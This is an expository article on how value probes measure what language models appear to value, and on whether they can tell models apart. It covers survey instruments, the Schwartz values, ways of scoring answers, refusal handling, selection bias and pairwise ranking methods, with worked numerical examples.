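# Whether value probes can tell language models apart

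## What a value probe is and what makes one expressive

A value probe is a fixed procedure that turns a language model's answers into numbers describing what the model appears to value. The procedure consists of a list of questions, a format in which a researcher puts them to the model, and a rule for scoring the replies. Each question, statement or scenario on the list is an item. The numbers that come out for one model, one per item or one per value, are that model's value profile. (In machine learning, "probe" can also mean a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Value probes work on outputs: the text a model writes, or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.)

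A single question from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international opinion survey, can serve as a very small probe. Respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reproduces the full wording. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the same question to 12 models under 30 sets of instructions, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly, combative) and in how they described the respondent. GPT-4o answered 10 every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from the one it gave under the reference instructions in 25 of the 29 other cases, with a standard deviation of 1.23 points.

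These answers do not establish that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hold different attitudes. Any single number for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on which instructions the researcher chose. GPT-4o answered 10 throughout, but so did GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini, so the item does not distinguish GPT-4o from those three.

People want such comparisons for practical reasons. Nguyen and Ahmad mention developers who audit models for cultural fairness, policymakers who worry that a few systems will make cultures more alike, and researchers who try to interpret model behaviour. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) adds that people now get information and advice from these systems, and that companies build them into content moderation and search, where users may not notice them. Anyone who wants to change a model's values also needs to measure them before and after.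 All these people would learn little from a profile that looked the same for every model.

### Ratings, actions and free text

The most common evidence is a rating on a questionnaire. Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and asked for a whole number on the survey's scale. Ratings are easy to collect, and human answers to the same questions already exist. But the ratings are the model's descriptions of itself, which may be bland or flattering.

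Researchers can instead describe a situation and see which action the model favours. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds scenarios of this kind around WVS questions. In one, paired with a question on the importance of family, a person's spouse suggests that the spouse's elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. The model rates each action separately, and the difference between the ratings shows which one it prefers. The scenario need not name family as a value. But researchers have to decide beforehand which value each action expresses, and a preference for the assisted living facility could come from a view about good medical care.

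In the third approach, the model writes freely and a scorer, usually another language model, assigns values to the text. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) used GPT-4o to write five open-ended questions for each value. Its prompt warned that direct questions can draw generic or overly favourable replies, and recommended dilemmas in which two values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) combined free text with ratings. Each of ten models gave 40 self-ratings and then 1,440 answers to value conflicts. GPT-4o scored how closely the behaviour in each answer complied with a value (1 to 6) and how far the answer endorsed the value ethically (−2 to +2). Free text is probably the closest of the three approaches to ordinary use, but the profile depends on the scorer as well as the model being tested.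 Two profiles may therefore differ because of how the scorer reads two styles of writing.

### The ten Schwartz values and their questionnaires

Many probes take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten values from people's biological needs, the requirements of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the last value is also next to the first.

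| Value | Goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
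| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

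Adjacent values on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement lies beside power because seeking personal success tends to strengthen one's social position, and across from benevolence because seeking success also tends to get in the way of helping others. Stimulation and tradition conflict because pursuing novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they prioritize, but the pattern of conflicts seems to be much the same everywhere. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

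Two families of questionnaires measure these values in people. The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) lists 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" for universalism and "wealth" for power, each with a short explanation. Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest against these on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) uses short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them. It has a 40-item version, a 21-item version that is part of the European Social Survey, and a revised 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, which covers the 19 narrower values.

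*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains the indirect format by noting that people may have no clear abstract idea of their own values and still recognise them when they compare themselves with somebody. This reasoning may not carry over to a language model, which has no life of its own to compare, but researchers use the format anyway. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to six models with a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). They averaged three items to get the raw score for each value, which produced a profile of 19 numbers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the older list of ten values and represents value answers with one dimension for each.

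Even with human respondents, a questionnaire with items for ten values does not always distinguish all ten. When Schwartz analysed how people's answers clustered in each sample, all ten values were distinct in only 30% of the samples that took the SVS, 44% for the 40-item PVQ, and about 80% for both the 21-item version and the PVQ-RR. The percentages are not fully comparable, because the 21-item samples were larger and came from richer countries, and both conditions make the values easier to distinguish. Still, if a language model's answers to the SVS do not separate two neighbouring values, that alone does not indicate a problem with the model.

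### The World Values Survey

The WVS is a long series of questions on social, moral, religious and political matters, which interviewers have put to people in successive waves since 1981. It is not based on Schwartz's theory and does not yield ten scores. Most probes use the wave that ran from 2017 to 2022. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that this wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The WVS appeals to researchers because it provides each country's distribution of answers to every question. A model's profile is typically a list of answers or answer distributions, one per question, which researchers can compare with those of Germany or Egypt.

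There is no standard set of WVS questions for testing models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used 101. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used 143, after dropping questions about income, health and personal experience and changing others so that models would refuse less often ("your life" became "human life"). Shen and colleagues used 206. By the definition above, these are three different probes, and their profiles are not interchangeable.

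Rewording a question can also make it noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad rephrased a question on the importance of God because one model kept refusing the original, and the rephrased item became the noisiest of their ten. When they restored the survey's own wording, it was only the sixth noisiest.

Another worry about the WVS is that current models were very likely trained on both its questions and its published results, since the survey is old and researchers often use it to test models. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason.

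### Robust and empty, or varied and random

Researchers usually check first for robustness, which is how little a profile changes when the questions are reworded or laid out differently but keep their meaning. If a model calls family "very important" when that option is labeled A, but switches to "not very important" when "very important" is labeled D, we can't infer what the model values from its answer.

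Robustness alone is worth very little, though, as an example from Shen and colleagues shows. Suppose a scoring rule gives every option equal probability, regardless of the question or its wording. With four options, each gets 25%. Rewording the question can't change these numbers, so the probe is perfectly robust, but the profile is meaningless. Shen and colleagues conclude that researchers also need a way to measure how much information a profile conveys.

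This example could arise in practice. When Shen and colleagues score generated text, they spread any reply that contains no valid option equally over all the options, so a model that refuses a question every time would receive exactly the uniform profile. In Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declined the question on homosexuality under all 30 sets of instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad treat this as a missing value, because otherwise the refusals would count as perfect stability.

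A probe can also fail in the opposite way, by producing variation that has nothing to do with the models. If the scoring rule ignores the model and draws a random number from 1 to 10 for each item, two profiles will differ by 3.3 points per item on average, whether they come from different models or the same one. A reader who compares only profiles of different models could mistake this variation for a difference in values.

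Expressiveness is the amount of information a profile carries about the model. Both of these imaginary probes lack it, since a constant or random profile carries no such information. Separation is the part of expressiveness that concerns differences between models. A probe separates two models if their profiles differ by more than two profiles of the same model do. A difference between two models' profiles therefore doesn't show that the probe separates them until someone has run it again on at least one of the models, preferably with changes in wording that shouldn't matter.

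Real probes often fall short of this. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread of answers over ten repetitions to the spread over the 30 sets of instructions, and compared the sum with the spread between the models' average answers. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Adding the two sources of noise is strict, and a gentler way of combining them would give a lower count. However, the repetitions could capture only part of the randomness in the commercial models, which lowers the count. Steady answers to one question also don't guarantee a reliable profile. GPT-4o was steady on homosexuality, but its noise exceeded the spread between models on six of its ten questions.

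Questions still need to be repeated, even with newer models. When Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 76.9% of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15.1%.

### Three meanings of expressiveness

A probe may supply one kind of information about a model without supplying others. If one model rates every PVQ item 6 and another rates every item 4, their profiles separate the models perfectly but contain no information about priorities, because neither model rates any value above another. Value researchers normally subtract each respondent's average from their ratings, as Rozen and colleagues did, and this would turn both profiles into rows of zeros.

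A value probe cannot tell models apart if they all rank benevolence and universalism highest and power lowest, with gaps between values that are the same from model to model. Each profile would still distinguish clearly between values, and it might even accurately describe what developers have trained the models to express. Some researchers hold that existing questions mainly bring out such shared values.

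A value profile can respond to context and predict behaviour without differing from model to model. It might move in the right direction when the prompt names a country, or agree with the actions a model prefers in a concrete situation. Either result would be good evidence that the profile is connected to something outside the questionnaire. But if all models value family highly and favour the actions that fit, the probe predicts behaviour well and still does not tell the models apart. It is also possible for two models to differ reliably in how they fill in a questionnaire and behave alike everywhere else.

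Shen and colleagues, who use the word "expressive" in their title, test only this last meaning. One test uses prompts that name a country, and the other uses ratings of value-based actions. Their uniform rule would fail both because it never responds to anything. But neither test compares the models' profiles, so a probe could pass both even if every model in the study had the same profile.

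## How answers are turned into a profile

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. So when a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question about how important family is, each option has some probability of being the answer, even though a user would see only one letter.

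Shen and colleagues compare three common ways of estimating these probabilities. Each method gives every option in a question a number, and the numbers add up to 1. The methods can disagree a lot about the same model. For example, suppose a question has two options and the model, at the point where it should answer, gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%.

### Token logits

The first method reads the logits of the option labels ("A", "B" and so on) at the position where the reply begins. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

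pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of label i, and the sum runs over the valid labels only. In the example, this gives the correct result of 90% and 10%. The method needs one pass through the model per prompt and has no randomness, so even a slight preference shows up.

However, the formula uses only the probabilities of the labels. Suppose label A has a probability of 0.6%, B has 0.2%, and C and D have 0.1% each, while the other 99% belongs to words that might open a refusal. Softmax over the labels gives 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. A model that always answers with a letter, in those proportions, would get the same profile.

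*Look at the Text* (2024) explains why researchers adopted the method anyway. Earlier models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly and often wrote continuations that nobody could interpret, so ranking the options by probability was a sensible way to get an answer. Chat models reply more freely, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first token can then mislead. The reply may open with other words ("I believe the answer is A") or with a valid label that isn't the answer ("A possible answer could be C").

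Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable label differs from the option the model chooses in its written answer. They asked six chat models 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, ten times each, with the options in a different order each time. The two answers disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

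Showing the models an example of the right format often made things worse. The example ended in "Answer: C", and for the largest Llama 2 model, C was then the most probable label about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so a first-token profile would mostly have reflected the example. These models are old, and the larger ones did much better, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems.

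### Sequence perplexity

The second method scores the whole answer, such as "A. Very important", instead of just the letter. The researcher appends each option to the prompt in turn and reads the probability of every token in it. If an answer has m tokens with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, its perplexity is

PPLᵢ = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(−1/m)

This is the inverse of the tokens' geometric mean, and a low value means that the model finds the answer unsurprising. Shen and colleagues invert the perplexities and normalise them:

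pᵢ = PPLᵢ⁻¹ / Σⱼ PPLⱼ⁻¹

If every answer is one token long, this method gives the same result as the first. The model doesn't have to follow instructions, so the method also suits models that can only continue text. But the researcher must be able to see the probability the model assigns to an answer it did not write.

Taking the geometric mean can make a model's preference look much weaker. If both options in the example are four tokens long and the model is certain of every token after the letter, the inverse perplexities are 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 0.97 and 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 0.56. These normalise to 63% and 37%, so a preference of nine to one shrinks to less than two to one. Shen and colleagues find this method the most robust of the three overall, but some of that robustness may simply reflect this shrinkage.

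The method can also favour longer options. Suppose a model gives 55% to "Very important" and 45% to "Not at all important", and again gives 100% to the text after the letter. If the letter, the full stop and every word each take one token, the first answer has four tokens and the second has six. Their inverse perplexities are 0.861 and 0.875, so "Not at all important" scores higher because it is longer.

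### Labels with and without a space

Both methods depend on how a model divides text into tokens. For many models, "D" and "D" with a space in front of it are different tokens with different logits. In Llama 3.1, for example, their token IDs are 35 and 423 (*Mind the Gap*, 2025). A researcher whose prompt ends in "Answer:" has to decide which logit to read, and there is no agreed convention. Even Lighteval, a widely used evaluation framework, handles the space differently from one dataset to another.

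On value questions, reading answers from the wrong version of the labels can ruin a profile. Shen and colleagues report that some models, such as Bloomz, put more weight on labels with a leading space. In some cases, switching between labels with and without the space changed the answers to more than half of the questions, even though the model and prompt stayed the same. Shen and colleagues took both versions of each label into account in their own experiments.

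On knowledge tests the effect is usually smaller, but it can still change which model ranks first. *Mind the Gap* tested 15 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 fields. Reading the label with its space raised every model's accuracy, by 2.5 percentage points at most. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first without the space, with 82.3% to Qwen 2.5 72B's 81.9%, but Qwen ranked first with it, with 83.2% to Llama's 82.6%. On HellaSwag, another multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen's accuracy rose by over 11%.

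The probabilities also changed, which matters for a profile built from them. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

*Mind the Gap* recommends always reading the label together with the space before it. This raises accuracy on exams, which is a good argument for doing it there. Value questions have no correct answer, so the argument doesn't carry over directly, and it seems safer to add the probabilities of the label with and without the space before normalising. Numbering the options can avoid the problem for some models. With Llama 3.1 8B, *Mind the Gap* found identical results either way, because the tokenizer keeps the space separate from the digit.

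### Text generation

The third method lets the model write N replies, extracts the chosen option from each, and counts:

pᵢ = nᵢ / N

Here nᵢ is the number of replies that choose option i. This method needs only the model's text, and it scores the answers a user would see. However, a small sample can miss a good deal.

How much it misses depends partly on the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower one makes the likely options more likely and the others less likely. Shen and colleagues drew ten replies at temperature 1 but describe five replies at 0.7 as a common setup.

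Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises each probability in the example to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since 0.9^1.43 ≈ 0.860 and 0.1^1.43 ≈ 0.037, the second option's share falls from 10% to about 4.2%. The chance that none of the five replies contains that option is (1 − 0.042)⁵, or about 81%, the figure Shen and colleagues give. In those cases the profile is 100% and 0%, the same as for a model that would never choose the second option.

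Collecting more replies solves only part of this. At a temperature of 0.7, the second option's share would settle near 4% with more replies, rather than at the correct 10%. At a temperature of 1, it would settle at 10%, but five replies would miss the option 59% of the time, and ten would miss it 35% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the likeliest token, so preferences of 51% and 99% both come out as 100%.

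Sampling can also create false differences. Suppose a model is evenly split between two options, and a researcher asks it the same question in two runs of ten. The first option's share will differ between the runs by about 18 percentage points on average. With 100 replies per run, the average difference is still nearly 6 points.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Result when the model's probabilities are 90% and 10% |
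|---|---|---|
| Token logits | Logits of the labels where the reply begins | 90% and 10% |
| Sequence perplexity | Probability of every token in a supplied answer | 63% and 37%, if both answers have four tokens |
| Text generation | Written replies | 96% and 4% on average at temperature 0.7, but usually 100% and 0% with five replies |

All three rows describe the same model. If one team publishes a profile based on perplexity and another publishes one based on sampled text, any difference between the profiles could come entirely from the scoring.

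Some comparisons discard the probabilities and keep only the most likely option. This makes profiles easier to read but loses information. Shen and colleagues point out that a model split 10% to 90% between two options gives the same final answer as one split 40% to 60%.

### Refusals and invalid answers

Researchers who use generated text need a rule for matching each reply to an answer option, and simple rules can be inaccurate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, string matching classified only 55% of the replies to the opinion questions correctly. A classifier they trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies reached 99%.

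Some replies contain no valid option at all, usually because the model refuses. As mentioned earlier, Shen and colleagues spread such replies evenly over the options. If a question has K options and the model gives no valid answer a share r of the time, the profile becomes

pᵢ = (1 − r) × cᵢ + r / K

where cᵢ is option i's share of the valid answers. Take a model that chooses "very important" whenever it answers, but refuses half the time. With four options, "very important" gets 62.5% and each of the others gets 12.5%. As r grows, the profile approaches 25% for everything.

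This doesn't change which option a model chose most often, since every option gains the same amount, but it matters a lot when comparing full distributions. If two models both refuse half the time, the gap between them on each option is half what it would be among their valid answers. If two models agree perfectly whenever they answer, but one refuses more often, their profiles will still differ.

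A researcher can treat refusals as missing, which preserves the pattern of the valid answers, but the resulting profile may then rest on very few replies. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a separate answer, which can make models look very different: the smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the time and the largest less than 10%. It is hard to say whether that is a difference in values or in safety training. Reporting the refusal rate next to the profile would at least let readers judge.

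Reading a model's answers from its token logits can completely hide refusals. When Wang and colleagues let Llama 2 7B write its responses, it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, yet its label probabilities still yielded an answer to each one.

### What closed models allow

The first two methods need token probabilities, which the company selling access to a model may or may not provide. Shen and colleagues left out closed models such as ChatGPT because they do not provide full token probabilities. A list of only the few most likely tokens may be enough for the first method if it includes all the labels. It is rarely enough for sequence perplexity, which needs the probability of every word in every option, including options the model would never choose.

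Access to log probabilities may be narrowing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote the error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one user got some from GPT-5.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These are users' experiences, not company policy, and could soon be out of date.

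Even full probabilities would be less useful for models that reason before they answer. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn that model's thinking off, and any response can begin with it. The first token may therefore be part of the reasoning rather than the answer. A researcher could wait for the final letter, but its probability depends on the reasoning before it. The model might be almost certain of A after one line of thought and almost certain of D after another, and a researcher would only discover this by sampling repeatedly.

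With closed models, researchers can often only generate text, and they have less control over it than with open models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if a user sets the temperature or prefills the reply, which means writing the beginning of it for the model. Shen and colleagues used prefilling in one of their prompts, starting the reply with "Certainly! I would select option". OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, though GPT-5.2 does with reasoning set to "none". Without knowing the temperature, a researcher who finds an option in 4% of replies can't tell whether the model's underlying probability for it is 4% or 10%.

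### From pairwise choices to a ranking

In some probes, the language model chooses between two values at a time. A dilemma might set benevolence against tradition, and the researcher records which one the reply favours. After many such dilemmas, a statistical model turns the choices into one score per value.

The simplest is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each value a strength θ and assumes that

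P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(B) − θ(A)))

Researchers look for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If benevolence has a strength of 1 and tradition has 0, benevolence should beat tradition in 73% of comparisons. Strengths of 6 and 5 would predict the same result, so researchers fix the average strength at an arbitrary number, such as zero. The scores therefore show the model's priorities among the listed values, but not whether it cares much about any of them.

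Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve in other units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The usual Elo procedure updates the ratings after each contest. A's new rating is R(A) + K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability the formula predicted, and K sets the size of the step. This makes sense for chess players, who get better or worse over time. But a fixed language model presumably has the same values throughout a test, and Elo updates let the order of the questions affect the result. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the contests at once avoids that.

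TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, represents each strength as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Its win probability is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(2β² + σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is the amount of luck in a single contest. As results come in, σ normally shrinks. TrueSkill thus reports how uncertain each score is, which a basic Elo rating does not.

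All three put the values on a single scale, which can hide real preferences. For example, a model might favour security over achievement, achievement over benevolence, and benevolence over security, each 70% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three values equal strength, which is the same profile a model choosing at random would get.

Publishing only the order of the values discards much more information. A ranked list puts one value first and another second whether the first wins 51% of their comparisons, a gap of about 7 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49)), or 99%, a gap of about 798 points.

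Ranking values can badly distort comparisons between models. Suppose benevolence beats tradition 51% of the time in one model, 49% in another and 99% in a third. Benevolence then ranks above tradition in the first and third models and below it in the second, although the first two are almost identical.

A margin of 7 points is also very hard to establish. With 100 contests, the standard error of an even win rate is 5 percentage points, so a result of 51 to 49 is almost no evidence of a real difference. A 51% win rate would be two standard errors above an even split only after about 10,000 independent contests. With Elo updates and a K of 32, a common choice in chess, one more loss by the leader would move the gap by about 33 points and reverse the order.

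## How option order and prompt wording flatten or scramble profiles

All the scoring methods described so far assume that a model picks an option for its content. But language models also favour options because of their position in the list or the letter beside them, which is known as selection bias. On a value question, this bias can make a model appear to have a strong preference when it has none. Researchers usually correct for it by averaging over several orders, but this can make a real preference look very weak.

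### What rotation does to a profile

Suppose a model picks "A" whatever the options are. If a question about family lists four options from "very important" to "not at all important", the model's profile is 100% "very important". If the researcher reverses the list, the profile becomes 100% "not at all important". If the researcher instead rotates the options so that each appears once in each position, and then averages the results, every option gets exactly 25%, even though the model picked "A" every time.

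Most models are less extreme. Suppose a share b of a model's choices follow position and the rest follow content. A full rotation splits the position-based choices equally among the options, so the previous section's formula for refusals applies, with b in place of r. If the model follows position 70% of the time and otherwise always picks its preferred option, that option gets 30% + 17.5% = 47.5%, and each of the other three gets 17.5%.

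A second model with the same habit and the opposite preference would have the same profile with two options swapped. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, measures how far apart the models are on a scale from 0 to 1. If both models answered on content alone, the distance would be 1, but after rotation it is only 0.3.

Rotation is not to blame for this. If both models lean towards A, and their preferred options are at A and D, a single fixed order gives 100% A for one and 70% A, 30% D for the other. The distance is also 0.3, and both models seem to prefer the same option. Rotation at least ranks each model's real favourite highest. It also removes false differences. Two models that both prefer the option at B, but lean towards A and D respectively, are 0.7 apart in the fixed order and identical after rotation.

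A researcher can try to undo the shrinkage. Over a full rotation, the model in the example picks the label A 77.5% of the time, which implies that b is 0.7. Subtracting the uniform part of the profile and dividing by 0.3 then recovers the original preference, but the division also multiplies any sampling error by more than three.

The correction also depends on how the bias works. Position might shift a model's probabilities instead of determining some of its choices outright. Suppose a model favours X over Y by three to one on content, and the label A multiplies an option's odds by four. The model then picks X 92.3% of the time when X is labelled A and 42.9% when it is labelled B. Averaging the two percentages gives 67.6%, which is too low, but taking the geometric mean of the two odds gives the correct 75%.

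Researchers who use rating scales often reverse the options instead of rotating them, since a rotated scale would start in the middle and jump from one end to the other. With reversal alone, a model that always picks A would get 50% at each end of the scale and nothing in between, so its profile would resemble a sharply divided population instead of being flat.

### Forty-three models and a census survey

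Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that averaging over orders flattened the profiles of many real models almost completely. They took 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and put them to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They read the probabilities of the answer letters, first with the options in their original order and then in every possible order. (For questions with more than six options they stopped at 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at 50.)

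They measure A-bias as the share of answers labelled A across all option orders, minus the share expected by chance. The model in the example above would score 0.775 − 0.25 = 0.525. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often gave the same answer almost every time.

To see how much the answers varied, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used normalised entropy:

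H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

Normalized entropy is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when they are spread evenly across the options. For human answers, it varies a lot between questions. The census population splits almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The models' entropy hardly depended on the question and rose with model size. After averaging over option orders, base models, which have learned only to continue text, scored about 1 on every question, whatever their size. Most of the earlier differences between them came from selection bias.

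A model can still have a preference when its entropy is close to 1. The profile with 47.5% for one option and 17.5% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.92. If the model followed content only 10% of the time, the entropy would be 0.99, which is hard to distinguish from 1 on a chart. So these results show only that any preferences the base models had were weak in this format, not that they had none.

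The survey mostly asks about facts such as sex and income, which a language model doesn't have, so an even split may be the most sensible answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results with opinion surveys, including the WVS.

After instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, entropy varied much more from question to question, so the content of the questions was having some effect. The answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. A-bias was about as strong as in base models.

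This matters for studies of which people a model resembles, because a nearly uniform profile will be closest to whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups had the most evenly spread answers in the same surveys, within each division by politics, income and religion. The match may therefore be unrelated to anything the models had learned about those groups.

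### Letters and positions

When a model favours the first option, the cause could be the position or the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by shuffling letters and positions independently for several families of base models. Letter bias was more common and persisted in larger models, while position bias declined more with size.

Models may favour option A because so many English sentences begin with the word "A". In a test of this idea, option B was relabelled "I", which begins even more sentences, and small models switched to favouring I. With letters of roughly equal frequency, such as R, S and N, letter bias fell somewhat but position bias grew, so choosing neutral labels is not a reliable fix.

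Models also differ in which answer letters they choose most often. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on 1,000 knowledge questions, with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. If researchers give two such models a value questionnaire in one fixed order, part of the difference between their profiles will come from these letter preferences. That part will recur every time they repeat the test, so it will look reliable.

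Repeating the same prompt does little to reduce bias from option order, because each repetition contains that bias. Didenko and colleagues cite a reliability analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Extra queries are usually more useful if they present the options in new orders.

### Comparison with human response biases

People are also sensitive to the form of a question, so some sensitivity in a model doesn't prove that its answers are meaningless. In written surveys, respondents tend to favour options near the top of a list and to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models react in the same ways, using 2,578 pairs of questions built from Pew surveys. Some pairs differed in ways known to sway people, such as reversing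 the options, removing the middle of a scale or asking about "forbidding" instead of "not allowing". Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. Each of nine models answered every question 50 times.

None of the models matched the human pattern across all five biases, and some of their shifts went in the opposite direction. All nine also reacted to the typos. Llama 2 chat models, which were trained on human ratings of replies, were less sensitive than base models to the wording that sways people, but reacted more strongly to the harmless changes in 23 of 29 comparisons. Researchers therefore can't assume that a correction developed for human surveys will work on a model, since the model may have a different bias.

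### Three prompts and two kinds of instability

Shen and colleagues examined wording and option format separately, using their 206 WVS questions. They wrote three prompts: the first gave a plain instruction, the second also supplied the opening words of the reply, and the third included a worked example ("Which animal lives in the water?", with the answer "D. Fish"). To test selection bias, they reversed the options so that "very important" moved from A to D, or replaced the letters with other labels such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. For this test, they first averaged over the three prompts to isolate the effect of the options.

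They used two measures. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the most probable option changes between two versions of the test. Jensen-Shannon distance compares the full distributions and is zero when they are identical. The table shows how much profiles taken from token logits change when the prompt changes. For the "after correction" columns, Shen and colleagues estimated each model's bias towards each label, using all three prompts and all rotations of the options, and removed it.

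| Model | Mismatch | Mismatch after correction | Distance | Distance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 57.4% | 40.3% | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| Bloomz 7B | 63.1% | 32.2% | 0.408 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.9% | 27.0% | 0.473 | 0.268 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 21.7% | 17.5% | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 32.2% | 22.7% | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 13.6% | 11.7% | 0.139 | 0.119 |

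Before correction, a new prompt changed Llama 3.1 8B's top answer on about 60% of the questions. The larger models were much steadier under all three scoring methods. The correction helped in every case, but 10 of the 13 models in the full set still had a mismatch rate above 20%.

Falcon's results look like an example of flattening. After correction, its distributions hardly moved when the prompt changed, but its top answer still changed on 40% of the questions. The most likely explanation is that the corrected distributions were almost uniform, so tiny shifts decided which option came first. Judged only by the distance between distributions, Falcon would seem to have become the most robust model in the table.

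When the prompt changed, sequence perplexity had lower Jensen-Shannon distances than the other methods for every model. The shrinkage described in the previous section could explain part of this difference. It wouldn't explain a lower mismatch rate, at least when the options are equally long, because it doesn't change which option ranks first. Perplexity had a clearly lower mismatch rate only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. In the Llama and Qwen models, generated text was less sensitive to selection bias than token logits.

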